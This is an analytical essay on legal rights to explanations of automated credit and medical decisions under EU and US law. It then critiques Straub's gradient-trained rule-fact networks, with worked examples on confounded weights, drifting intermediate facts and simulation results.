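The CJEU, the EU's highest court, settled the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the information it disclosed made the customer look very creditworthy, which did not fit the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the agency disclose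 the customer's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor and the ranges that earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after the assessment, so that the customer could check whether the agency's explanation was accurate.

The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The agency must therefore explain how it reached the result it actually used, including any difference from the result it gave the customer. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

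This is a duty to be truthful. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For our applicant, the lender would explain that without the missed payment the score would have been 5 instead of 8, and it would have approved the loan. This explanation describes the model, and the ruling does not require the lender to know whether the applicant would also have been more likely to repay. The GDPR comes closest to setting a statistical standard in recital 71, which recommends "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling.

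A newer Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a relevance requirement. Górski quotes its Article 18(3), which requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and no more than is necessary and proportionate for the loan. Under this article, a lender could justify using missed payments without showing that they cause default, but could not justify using the digit of an application number. Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear explanation of the assessment whenever it involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision.

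Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's online copy of the current text, *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then explain its role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Again, the account must be truthful, but there is no standard for how good the reasons must be. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the information must let people challenge the decision effectively.

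Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that in credit scoring, the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the GDPR right is also likely to overshadow Article 86.

On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but those duties are in Chapter III of the act and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Still, Article 86's practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. For systems already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, the act generally covers operators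 only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply.

The GDPR's rules may also change. *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (July 2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that proposed amendments were still before the European Parliament and the member states. It also reported that an early draft compromise among the states had dropped a plan to weaken Article 22.

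EU equality law still covers unequal effects, which it calls indirect discrimination. If a neutral rule puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, the organisation must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Evidence that a factor predicts default helps a lender show that its rule is appropriate, but not that it is necessary, because another factor might predict default as well with less unequal results.

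### Software that advises doctors

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professionals must be able to review the basis of each recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration recommends that developers describe the method in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of validation studies.

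Developers who follow this guidance give doctors a truthful account and some statistical evidence, and leave them to judge the causes. A doctor who reviewed the asthma rule would see that it came from hospital patients, and would probably object to it. Doctors would be less likely to catch a misleading rule that fits what they expect. Software outside the exemption is a medical device, and the legal standard for devices is safety and effectiveness. That standard is closer to a test of what happens when doctors act on the recommendation.

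### Whether a defence needs causation

None of these rules requires a lender or developer to prove that a factor causes the outcome. Juliane Kokott, an advocate general who advises the CJEU, made an argument for requiring more in a 2010 insurance case. An EU directive on equal treatment included an exception that allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Kokott recommended that the court strike down this exception. She distinguished biological differences from differences that are only statistically associated with sex and may come from people's work or habits. She thought insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for those other factors. The court struck down the exception in 2011, but on the narrower ground that an exception without a time limit contradicted the directive's aim of equal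 treatment.

A causal standard would also protect people who act on the reasons they receive. Górski mentions explanations that tell a refused applicant what to change, such as cancelling credit cards. Suppose people in financial trouble open new accounts, so people with many cards default more often. An applicant who cancels three cards and reapplies may get the loan with the same income and debts. The explanation was truthful, but the applicant is no more likely to repay. If enough people follow the same advice, the number of cards will stop predicting default.

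Requiring every factor to be causal would exclude some of the most useful ones. A missed payment, for example, may do little to cause a later default, but matters to a lender mainly as a sign of money trouble that the application form does not show. Causation would also be hard to prove, since nobody can randomly assign people to lose their jobs. Statistical soundness is easier to enforce because an examiner can check predictions against what borrowers later did.

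A causal reason can still be unlawful. If employers discriminate against women, being a woman lowers a person's income and so can raise the risk of default. Sex would then be a cause of default, and a purely causal standard would let lenders use it. Lenders would still need separate rules on protected characteristics and their proxies.

Unlike both sides, Górski asks for a justification that links the facts of the case to the legal and contractual rules. Judges are not expected to describe their brain activity when they give a ruling, but they also cannot simply report that an expert witness decided the case. Likewise, a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score. This is a fair objection to letters full of weights and formulas. But a bank could write a persuasive justification for a decision its model reached on other grounds, so it also has to give a truthful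 account of the factors used.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the claim that a factor causes the outcome with the claim that an action improves the outcome for people with that factor. Straub's description of indefensible decisions suggests that a system should learn the first, but a decision's effectiveness depends only on the second. For example, doctors can use fever to decide who gets a drug if trials show that feverish patients benefit from it, even though the fever did not cause the disease.

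The amount of evidence a decision-maker needs about an action depends on what will change. A lender that keeps its terms the same can rely on past loans to judge the kinds of people it has approved before, but not those it has always refused. A lender that plans to cut credit limits also needs evidence of the cut's effects.

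## Rule networks in which training changes only the weights

Straub uses a rule-fact network to avoid indefensible decisions. Experts decide which facts may influence which others, and training changes only the weights. According to Straub, the system cannot learn non-causal relationships because training cannot add links.

Training rule weights predates Straub's system. *The Automatic Training of Rule Bases that Use Numerical Uncertainty Representations* (2013) optimises the weights of an existing rule base by steepest descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The method also needs a large, representative training set and a numerical measure of performance. Other researchers proposed putting experts' rough rules into a neural network and refining them through training. Straub objects that the neural network could still form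 invalid relationships during training, and so trains the rule network itself.

### How the network computes an answer

A fact's value can stand for the probability that a statement is true, for how far a concept applies, or for how strongly something belongs to a group. If a rule's two inputs have the values F1 and F2 and the weights W1 and W2, its output is

F1 × W1 + F2 × W2

where W1 and W2 add up to 1. The lender's rule for "likely to default", with weights of 0.7 for heavy debt and 0.3 for missed payments, gave our applicant a value of 0.71.

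Experts chain rules together when they want more than two inputs. Suppose the lender adds a rule that computes "refuse" from "likely to default" (weight 0.6) and "unsteady job" (weight 0.4). Our applicant has a value of 0.5 for "unsteady job", so "refuse" comes to 0.6 × 0.71 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.626. Heavy debt now acts through two rules, and its *contribution* to "refuse" is the product of its weights in those rules, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Missed payments contribute 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the unsteady job contributes 0.4.

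The output of a rule is a weighted average of its two inputs, so it lies between them, and raising an input can never lower the output. Experts therefore have to word each fact so that a higher value should mean a higher output, which is why the lender's fact is "unsteady job" and not "steady job". If they get this wrong, training can shrink the fact's weight but can't reverse its effect.

Experts also choose the scale that turns raw data into values from 0 to 1. The lender gave debt payments of 45 percent of income a value of 0.8. If it had chosen 0.6 and kept the same weights, "likely to default" would have come to 0.57, below the original limit of 0.6 for refusing a loan.

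Several rules may compute the same fact, in which case the system keeps the last value computed (Straub, 2021, *Gradient descent training expert system*). The order in which rules run can therefore affect the answer. In the version described in *Implementation and Evaluation of a Gradient Descent-Trained Defensible Blackboard Architecture System* (Milbrath, Rivard and Straub, 2024), the user picks a start fact. The system runs every rule that has this fact as an input, then every rule that has one of their outputs as an input, and so on until it reaches the end of the network. Each rule runs only once, which prevents endless loops.

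The rules within each round run in random order. If two of them compute the same fact, the order determines which value is kept, so the same applicant could get different answers from two runs of the same network, which a lender would struggle to defend. Designers can avoid this by having only one rule compute each fact.

### How training changes the weights

In the 2024 version, a training step needs a value for the start fact and a target value for an end fact. The system runs the network, compares the end fact with the target, and adjusts weights along a single path between the two facts. It picks the path on which the start fact contributes most, using a modified form of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. It then changes the weight of each fact on the path by

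Dᵢ = (Cᵢ / C_total) × V × ΔR

where Cᵢ is that fact's contribution to the end fact and C_total is the sum of the contributions along the path. V is the velocity, a number between 0 and 1 that controls the size of each step. ΔR measures the error:

ΔR = |current − target| / max(current, target)

Milbrath and colleagues illustrate contributions with a network of six facts and three rules.

| Rule | Inputs and weights | Output |
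|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Fact 1 (0.5), fact 2 (0.5) | Fact 6 |
| Rule 2 | Fact 2 (0.8), fact 3 (0.2) | Fact 4 |
| Rule 3 | Fact 4 (0.6), fact 5 (0.4) | Fact 6 |

Fact 3 can reach fact 6 only through fact 4. Its contribution is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and fact 4 contributes 0.6, so C_total is 0.72. Suppose fact 6 currently has a value of 0.60, the target is 0.75 and the velocity is 0.1. Then ΔR is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2, and the changes are

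- for fact 3's weight, (0.12 / 0.72) × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0033
- for fact 4's weight, (0.6 / 0.72) × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0167

The weights rise to about 0.2033 and 0.6167. The weights in a rule must add up to 1, so fact 2's weight in rule 2 falls to 0.7967 and fact 5's weight in rule 3 falls to 0.3833.

Suppose facts 2, 3 and 5 have the values 0.65, 0.9 and 0.45. Before the step, fact 4 is 0.70 and the output, fact 6, is 0.60. After the step, fact 6 is about 0.605. This closes about 3 percent of the gap, and later steps get smaller as the error shrinks.

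The formula gives the size of a change but not its direction, because ΔR uses the absolute difference and is positive whether the output is too low or too high. In this example, raising both weights was correct because fact 3 was higher than fact 2, and fact 4 was higher than fact 5. If facts 2 and 3 were both 0.45 and fact 5 was 0.825, fact 6 would again start at 0.60, but raising fact 4's weight by the same amount would lower fact 6 to about 0.594, further from the target.

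Straub's 2021 papers supply the step missing from the 2024 formula. If the output needs to rise, the system gives more weight to a rule's higher-valued input and less to the other. If the output needs to fall, it does the opposite. A system built from the 2024 formula alone could raise the weights along a path but never lower them.

The error is also relative to the larger of the two values. A gap of 0.15 gives a ΔR of 0.2 when the values are 0.60 and 0.75, but a ΔR of 0.75 when they are 0.05 and 0.20. For the same absolute error, cases with low values therefore move the weights much more than cases with high ones. This could matter a good deal for a lender, since most applicants probably have a low risk of default.

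Straub's first paper calls the method gradient descent "style" training, which is a fair qualification. True gradient descent would change each weight in proportion to how strongly it affects the output. With the values above, fact 6 rises by 0.15 for each unit of weight that moves from fact 2 to fact 3, and by 0.25 for each unit that moves from fact 5 to fact 4, so the change in fact 3's weight would be three fifths of the change in fact 4's. Under Straub's formula it is one fifth, because a fact's contribution includes its own weight, which makes small weights change slowly. This is why the starting weights, which the user supplies, matter. Milbrath and colleagues set them all to 0.5 in most of their simulations.

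Training can also adjust a rule that has no effect on the answer. Fact 2 reaches fact 6 either through rule 1, with a contribution of 0.5, or through rules 2 and 3, with a contribution of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The system picks rule 1 because its contribution is higher. But when a run starts from fact 2, rules 1 and 2 run in the first round and rule 3 in the next, so rule 3 overwrites the value that rule 1 gave to fact 6, and the system can keep adjusting rule 1 without changing the final answer. Again, this can't happen if only one rule computes each fact.

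Milbrath and colleagues found that path-based training easily moves away from good weights after reaching them. In simulations with 500 steps, the best version most often appeared around step 300, so they added a mechanism that keeps the best version so far. In their simulations, "best" meant closest to the training target, so a developer working with real records would do better to choose the version that performs best on cases kept out of training.

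### One path or many

The original 2021 system spreads each correction more widely. It starts with the rules that compute the target fact directly, then works backwards through the rules that feed them until it finds no more. Every rule it finds gets a share of the correction. When a rule influences the target along several paths, only its highest contribution counts.

The formulas for Dᵢ and ΔR are the same as in 2024, but C_total now covers all contributing rules. Under either version, the changes along all the weights add up to V × ΔR, which was 0.02 in the example. If other rules added another 0.72 to C_total, the two weights in the example would change by half as much, and the remaining 0.01 would go to the other rules. The 2024 version updates fewer weights in each step, so it needs less memory access.

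Whichever way the system shares out a correction, someone has to decide which parts of the network to train. The pseudocode in Straub (2021), in *Assessment of Gradient Descent Trained Rule-Fact Network Expert System Multi-Path Training Technique*, has four options:

- One path, same facts: the start fact, the end fact and all the values stay the same in every step.
- One path, random facts: the start and end facts stay the same, but every fact gets a new random value before each step.
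- Multiple paths, same facts: the system picks a new start fact and end fact for each step.
- Multiple paths, random facts: both the path and the values change.

Training on multiple paths with the same values took a little over twice as long as training on one path. Drawing new values made training take more than five times as long, whether on one path or multiple paths.

These options are easy to simulate, because a computer can generate a complete "correct" network and look up the target for any fact. A lender has no such network, only records of what applicants reported and whether they repaid. It can use these records to train paths that end at "default", but to train a path that ends at an intermediate fact such as "strained budget", it would also have to find out how strained each applicant's budget was. Straub acknowledges that collecting data for paths throughout a network may be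 highly impractical. Using random values raises a different problem, because it treats every value of a fact as equally likely, and real facts often vary much less.

The missing data affect readability as well as accuracy. When training uses only the final outcome, an error in one weight can compensate for an error in another. Straub notes that the weights and the values of the intermediate facts may then differ considerably from the correct ones. The lender's network could predict default well and still give "strained budget" a high value for people whose budgets are comfortable. A refusal letter citing a strained budget would accurately report what the system computed, but the applicant would be right to dispute that claim.

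### Thresholds and actions

In the 2024 system, each rule can also have a lower and an upper threshold. If the rule's result falls between them, the system writes the result to the output fact. Otherwise the fact keeps its previous value. Milbrath and colleagues compare the thresholds to the activation functions of neural networks, which control how a node responds to its inputs.

A rule discards results outside its thresholds instead of capping them. Suppose "likely to default" starts at 0.3 and its rule has thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. If an applicant's debts produce a result of 0.79, the fact becomes 0.79. If slightly heavier debts produce 0.81, the fact stays at 0.3, and the applicant looks much safer. Raising an input can therefore lower the output. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 did best in the simulations, but those networks were random and their facts had no meaning. In a credit system,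 the safest upper threshold for a rule like this would be 1, so that strong evidence of risk is not discarded.

The other addition is the action, a command that belongs to a rule and runs whenever the rule's result falls between its thresholds. Actions come from the Blackboard Architecture, a 1985 design that lets a rule network act on its surroundings as well as give advice. The lender could use one action to order a credit report and another to send a refusal letter.

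The same two thresholds control the action and the recording of the result. If the lender raises the lower threshold to 0.6 so that the letter goes out only for values above that, the system will also stop recording results for values below it. To keep recording them, the lender would need a separate rule for the letter.

Training cannot create an action or move it to another rule, but it can change which people an action affects, because new weights move some results above a threshold and others below it. If training moved our applicant's result from 0.59 to 0.61, the refusal letter would go out, even though the rules and thresholds had not changed. A designer who approved the network before training has therefore approved the possible actions, but not the cases in which they run.

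Training also doesn't measure whether an action works. It compares the end fact with a target, and the formula includes nothing about what happened after the letter went out or the lender cut someone's credit limit. In the simulations, each action set a random fact to a random value, to imitate unpredictable new information. This is a reasonable stress test for training, but the effects of real actions depend on who receives them, as the credit card customers example showed.

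### Who draws the network

Straub says the main limitation of the approach is that people must build the network by hand. This takes time and requires people who understand the subject well. A neural network, by contrast, can model something nobody fully understands if it has enough examples.

In some fields, much of the network can be taken from existing written rules. Straub reports that a project to recommend sentences in American federal courts drew its rules from the federal sentencing guidelines and its training data from the US Sentencing Commission. A companion project on whether inventions qualify for a patent used the handbook for patent examiners. In a paper on both projects with Brown and Pezewski, Straub (2021) adds that the sentencing system takes account of the offender's characteristics as well as the guidelines. Someone has to decide which characteristics the network may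 include and what each may influence. If the targets are past sentences, training then moves the weights towards reproducing judges' past decisions. The NDSU Research Foundation, which lists a pending US patent on the method, also suggests it for diagnosing disease and approving loans, where there is often no official rulebook.

To reduce the manual work, Straub (2022) proposes in *Automating the Design and Development of Gradient Descent Trained Expert System Networks* that the developer start with a network larger and denser than the task needs, then train and prune it. People then review what is left, and the developer trains it again before use.

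The number of rules grows too fast to start with a fully connected network, though that would be the simplest option. If a rule can join any two facts to any third, 11 facts allow 495 rules, and 100 facts allow 485,100. In the 2021 simulations, fully connected networks of 11 facts took almost as long to train and run as ordinary networks of 100 facts.

Pruning can also remove a rule with two irrelevant inputs, which training cannot disable. The two weights in a rule must add up to 1, so training can reduce one of them to 0 but never both. The rule keeps computing its output from the irrelevant inputs until someone removes it.

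This procedure moves human judgement from the beginning of the process to the middle. In the original system, an expert had to think of each link and have some reason to draw it, whereas the dense network keeps every link that pruning or a reviewer doesn't remove. Suppose the lender's dense network links collection calls to default. Training would give this link a high weight. If pruning removes the links with the lowest weights, this one remains, and only the reviewer can keep it out of the finished system.

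A reviewer would probably notice the problem with the calls, since no applicant has received any yet. Plausible links are harder to judge, because a reviewer may take a high weight as evidence in their favour. An expert who drew the network before seeing any data could not have been swayed by the weights. One precaution would be to hide the weights and ask reviewers to give a reason for each link they keep.

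Retraining the network after the reviewer deletes the link from collection calls changes the remaining weights to make up for the lost accuracy. The lender would then use weights that the reviewer has never seen, unless someone looks at the network again.

Straub (2023) describes the permitted links more broadly in *Review and assessment of prior work on and future directions*, stating that the systems cannot learn anything outside "human-created or validated pathways". Under this description, a link no longer has to come from a person, as long as a person has approved it.

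Language models can do even more of the drafting. Straub (2024), in *Development of an Adaptive Multi-Domain Artificial Intelligence System Built using Machine Learning*, uses generative AI to create both the rule-fact network and the data for training it, drawing on available documents or on what the AI learned in its own training. The resulting system is meant to learn to make decisions in fields that are new to it. At a conference in North Dakota in November 2024, Straub also presented a system that uses a language model to fill such networks (*Overview of AI Development Efforts and the Opportunities They Provide*).

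A network from this process is as readable as one that experts drew. However, if the same language model supplies both the links and the training data, the data are unlikely to contradict the links. A model that has learned to associate asthma with higher survival from pneumonia could draw a link from asthma to low risk and then write patient records that fit it. Training would give the link a high weight without any evidence from real patients. Training on real hospital records would not correct the asthma link either, because the Pittsburgh records showed the same pattern.

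## Whether a fixed network prevents non-causal learning

The case for the rule-fact network as a protection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every link that the experts permit is valid.
2. Training cannot add a link.
3. Therefore, the trained system cannot learn an invalid relationship.

Claims about what a fixed network prevents became stronger between 2021 and 2024. In 2021, Straub wrote that the design "minimized" the potential for learning "a completely invalid correlation". In 2023, Straub described the limits on training as "ensuring that they don't learn invalid or non-causal associations". In 2024, Milbrath and colleagues credited the fixed structure with "preventing it from learning spurious correlations". The later systems fix the links in the same way as the first, so the stronger wording does not reflect a stronger constraint.

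The second premise is true by construction, so a system cannot use a link that is missing from its network. If the lender's experts leave out collection calls and the application number, no set of records can make the network use them, however closely they accompany default. The lender doesn't need a test to know this. That is very useful because, as Straub points out, a system that has learned non-causal associations can fail badly on certain data while performing well overall in tests.

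A fixed network can still use information that was deliberately left out if another input carries it. *Deceptive Online Content Detection Using Only Message Characteristics* (Liang and Straub, 2021) describes a rule-fact network trained to recognise deceptive posts on social media. An earlier version of the data set included post authors' names, and a system could have learned from it to associate deception with particular names, or with names typical of an ethnic group. The network cannot do that without the names, but it does use the speaker's background, which may be a proxy for some of the same information.

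A system with only valid links can still learn something false if training gives a link the wrong weight, or if a fact's meaning no longer matches its label.

### A valid link with a confounded weight

Suppose the risk of default depends on three things:

default = 0.5 × F1 + 0.2 × F2 + 0.3 × H

F1 is heavy debt, F2 is missed payments and H is job loss, all with values from 0 to 1. Losing a job also makes people miss payments, so H is a confounder. The application form has no question about job loss, and the experts draw a single rule from heavy debt and missed payments to default. Both links are valid because each fact adds to the risk.

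In the lender's records, people missed payments only because they had lost their jobs, and H always equalled F2. For these borrowers, the formula reduces to 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × F2, so the network fits the records perfectly with two weights of 0.5. It would also make no errors on held-out cases from the same period.

Then a fault at a payment company causes people with steady jobs to miss payments. One of them, with F1 = 0.2, F2 = 0.8 and H = 0, applies for a loan. The network's score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50, but the correct value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.26. A lender that refuses anyone scoring above 0.4 would reject this applicant, and the refusal letter would accurately list missed payments as the main reason.

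The weight also leads a lender to overestimate how much its help reduces risk. Suppose a borrower has lost a job, and the lender helps them catch up on missed payments, so that F2 falls from 0.8 to 0. The network's score drops by 0.40, but the real risk drops by only 0.16 because the job is still gone.

Straub's rules can distort weights even without a confounder, because the two weights in a rule must add up to 1. Suppose job loss, heavy debt and missed payments vary independently, with the same average and spread. The 0.3 that belongs to job loss must then be divided between the two known facts. An equal split minimizes the average squared error, giving heavy debt a weight of 0.65 and missed payments a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.2.

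Experts could repair this by adding a fact called "other causes" and fixing its value at the average for job loss. Training could then give the new fact a weight of 0.3 and leave the other weights correct. But the repair does not correct for the confounder, because when job loss always accompanies missed payments, the best fit gives "other causes" no weight and missed payments the full 0.5.

The fixed network does limit the error. For any applicant, the error is 0.3 × (F2 − H), so it can never exceed 0.3, the influence of the missing cause. A model that was free to use collection calls might rely on them almost entirely, and its error could be nearly as large as the whole scale.

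Straub's 2021 wording is also consistent with the example, since a weight of 0.5 that should be 0.2 is not a "completely" invalid correlation. The example contradicts the 2024 wording, because Milbrath and colleagues count non-causal correlations that may not apply in all circumstances as spurious, and the extra 0.3 on missed payments fits that description.

Asking applicants about job loss and adding it to the network solves the problem only if the records include people for whom job loss and missed payments differ. If H equals F2 for everyone, the network fits equally well with a weight of 0.2 for missed payments and 0.3 for job loss, with 0.5 and 0, or with any other pair that adds up to 0.5. The starting weights and the training method then determine which pair it learns. To get the right pair, the lender needs records from a time or place where people missed payments for other reasons,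 or experts who can set the weight from outside knowledge.

### Links that experts get wrong

The first premise depends on what "valid" means. Straub's 2021 paper describes the connections as "logically-valid and meaning-defined", which non-causal connections can also be. For example, Liang and Straub's network uses the emotion in a post to judge whether the post is deceptive, because people who write fake news often try to arouse their readers' emotions. The emotion is therefore an effect of the intent to deceive, and the network infers the cause from the effect, much as a doctor infers pneumonia from fever.

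This is a sensible way to detect deception, but the link could weaken if deceptive authors learned to write calmly. Liang and Straub nevertheless describe predefined pathways as "not susceptible to learning non-causal or inaccurate associations".

Experts can also be mistaken, and Straub acknowledges that building a network by hand may introduce errors. Much of the argument therefore depends on the experts' knowledge. The main protection against non-causal links is that the experts know enough to draw only causal ones, and the fixed network then prevents training from adding others.

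Data can influence the choice of links even though training cannot add any. Liang and Straub evaluated twelve network designs on their posts. If a lender tried twelve designs and kept the one with the lowest error, its records would in effect determine which of the experts' links were used, and it would probably keep a design that included collection calls.

Training weakens some bad links. If an expert combines heavy debt and the applicant's star sign in one rule, training will usually lower the weight on the star sign, though that weight may stay above 0 because the weights must add up to 1. But training strengthens a bad link when the fact is correlated with default without causing it, as collection calls are.

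The best argument for hand-drawn networks is that people can check them. A network with 100 rules has 200 links from an input to an output, each joining two named facts, so a panel of experts could discuss every link. The panel could not do this for a fully connected network of 100 facts. It would have to rely on its knowledge of the subject, however, because wrong rules may barely affect the hand-drawn network's accuracy.

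### What the simulations measured

Straub's 2021 simulations included networks with deliberately wrong rules. Each run started with a random "truth network", which supplied the correct answers. The program copied this network, reset the weights and, in some conditions, changed or added rules. It then trained the copy to reproduce the truth network's answer for one final fact. Each condition had 1,000 runs, and Straub averaged the absolute difference between the two networks' answers over the runs that finished.

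| Network in training | 11 facts, 1 round | 100 facts, 1 round | 100 facts, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 10% of rules changed | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| 25% of rules changed | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.087 |
| 50% of rules changed | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| 50% more rules added | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.090 |
| Random rules | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.226 |
| Fully connected | 0.315 | not run | not run |

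For comparison, a system that always output 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25 if the correct answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The random and fully connected networks had errors of about 0.25 or higher after one round of training. Further training barely helped the fully connected network, which still had an error of 0.312 after 100 rounds.

Straub concludes that much of the system's accuracy comes from the network's structure, and that the method is robust because small mistakes in drawing a network may often do little harm. The gap between the correct and random networks is consistent with the first conclusion.

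After 100 rounds, the networks with half their rules changed had an error of 0.084, compared with 0.083 for the correct networks. A developer who saw only these errors could not tell which networks had the wrong rules, so good accuracy in this case is hardly any evidence that the rules are right.

Straub suggests that training makes up for wrong rules by adjusting other weights. This may partly explain why the errors were close after 100 rounds, but it can't explain why they were already so close after one. At the velocity Straub used, the formula limits the total change in all the weights to 0.1 per round.

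Some of the changed rules probably lay off the path to the final fact and could not affect the answer, but this doesn't seem enough to explain the small increase in error either. Suppose the final fact depended on only one rule, and changing that rule did as much damage as replacing the whole network with a random one. Changing half the rules would change that rule half the time. In the networks of 100 facts with one round of training, the average error should then be about 0.17, midway between 0.090 for the unchanged network and 0.251 for a random one. The actual average was 0.091.

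The way Straub selected runs may explain some of the difference. The averages leave out runs in which the final fact never received a value, so a change that cut the only route to that fact could have removed the run from the results. Straub also does not specify what changing a rule involved, so the changes may have been minor. The simulations therefore do not establish that a network tolerates serious errors in the rules it uses.

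Training on multiple paths reduced the errors but did not reveal the wrong rules. In *Assessment of Gradient Descent Trained Rule-Fact Network Expert System Multi-Path Training Technique*, the correct networks had mean errors of 0.058 with constant fact values and 0.059 with random ones. Networks with half their rules changed had errors of 0.060 and 0.054. Those with only a tenth changed had higher errors than either group, at 0.067 and 0.065, so the error did not rise steadily with the number of wrong rules. Random networks again had much higher errors, at 0.178 and 0.170.

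More training did not reliably fix a bad run. When Straub increased the number of rounds from 1 to 1,000 in correct networks of 100 facts, the median error fell from 0.064 to 0.038, but the mean stayed at about 0.09. Among runs with an error above 0.1, the average error rose from 0.180 to 0.227. Straub thinks these runs were stuck in local minima, which are sets of weights that no small change can improve, even though better sets exist.

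None of these simulations contained a planted non-causal signal. The truth network's rules produced every correct answer, and the program assigned the starting values at random. There was no hidden job loss that influenced both an input and the outcome, and nothing equivalent to the collection calls. The fully connected network did badly because it was hard to train, not because it had learned a misleading shortcut. The results are therefore evidence about accuracy, but they don't show whether a fixed structure prevents non-causal learning. Testing that would require data in which relying on a non-causal association is an easy way to reduce the error.

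Later results have the same limitation or raise a new problem. In 2022, Straub reported a mean error as low as 3.9 percent, and a median of 1.2 percent, for the method of pruning an oversized network. With this method, the first premise holds only if the reviewers reject every bad link that pruning keeps.

Milbrath and colleagues also used random networks to produce their targets. With 100 facts, 100 rules and 10 training steps, the mean error was 0.128. It was 0.186 with 50 rules and 0.075 with 500. The error was lower with more rules, but each new rule adds two links that someone has to justify. Longer training alone made little difference, and the error was still 0.128 after 500 steps. Keeping whichever version came closest to the training target reduced the error to 0.011, but a network can match its target very closely even with a confounded weight.

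### Facts that stop matching their labels

Straub concedes that intermediate facts can drift from their correct values when training compensates for a wrong rule. They can also drift even when every link is right and the network gives the correct final answer for every applicant.

Suppose the lender's network has two rules. The first computes "strained budget" from heavy debt and high rent. The second computes "default" from strained budget and heavy debt. Heavy debt therefore reaches the outcome by two routes, one direct and one through strained budget. The table shows two sets of weights.

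| | Correct weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Strained budget | 0.5 × debt + 0.5 × rent | 0.25 × debt + 0.75 × rent |
| Default | 0.6 × budget + 0.4 × debt | 0.4 × budget + 0.6 × debt |
| Total contribution of rent | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 |
| Total contribution of debt | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both versions compute default as 0.7 × debt + 0.3 × rent, so they give the same default value for every applicant, and no amount of repayment data can distinguish them. But they compute strained budget differently. For an applicant with values of 0.2 for debt and 0.9 for rent, both give 0.41 for default, but the correct network gives 0.55 for strained budget and the learned one gives 0.725.

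*The Automatic Training of Rule Bases that Use Numerical Uncertainty Representations* reports a similar result for an older kind of rule-based system, with about 50 rules. The researchers trained it once from weights of zero, once from an expert's first estimates, and once from estimates the expert had refined over several attempts. All three trained versions beat the best version the expert had set by hand and did better than the expert had thought possible, but they ended up with different weights. Their performance also differed somewhat, and the best one had started from the expert's refined estimates, which is a good reason not to start from arbitrary weights.

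Other readable systems have the same weakness, often in a worse form. A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to turn raw data, such as an X-ray, into values for named concepts, and predicts the outcome from those values alone. Researchers call it leakage when the values carry information beyond what the concepts' names describe.

A model might output 0.91 for "fluid in the lung" on X-rays from one hospital and 0.94 on those from another, because the metal token is in a different place. A doctor would read both numbers as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart and predict more pneumonia at the one with sicker patients. The hospital therefore still influences the prediction, even though the model's structure permits only medical concepts.

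Straub's networks allow much less leakage. "Strained budget" is a weighted average of two named facts, so it can carry only information that those facts already contain. Leakage becomes a greater risk again if another model supplies the starting facts. For example, each post in Liang and Straub's system needs a value for emotion. If a neural network assigns that value, it could also reflect the post's topic or its author's dialect.

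Reasoning shortcuts occur in neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises concepts and fixed logical rules derive answers from them. The system takes a shortcut when it reaches the right answers from misidentified concepts. These systems are an especially close test of Straub's argument, because the rules can be entirely correct and training cannot change them.

Suppose a system uses a neural network to recognise two handwritten digits, then adds them by a fixed rule. The training data contain only two kinds of example, a 1 with a 3 (answer 4) and a 2 with a 3 (answer 5). Two sums are not enough to determine the values of three digits, so the network could learn to read 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. The system would still get every training example right, since 0 + 4 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5. Given a 1 and a 2, however, it would compute 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 3.

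More varied examples would help, and so would direct information about the concepts. If the developer labels the handwritten 3 as a 3, the correct readings of 1 and 2 follow from the two sums. Similarly, once the lender knows that the correct value of strained budget is 0.55 for the applicant with 0.2 for debt and 0.9 for rent, the weights in the first rule must both be 0.5. The repayment records then determine the weights in the second rule. Real budget assessments contain errors, so the lender would need a sample of applicants instead of one.

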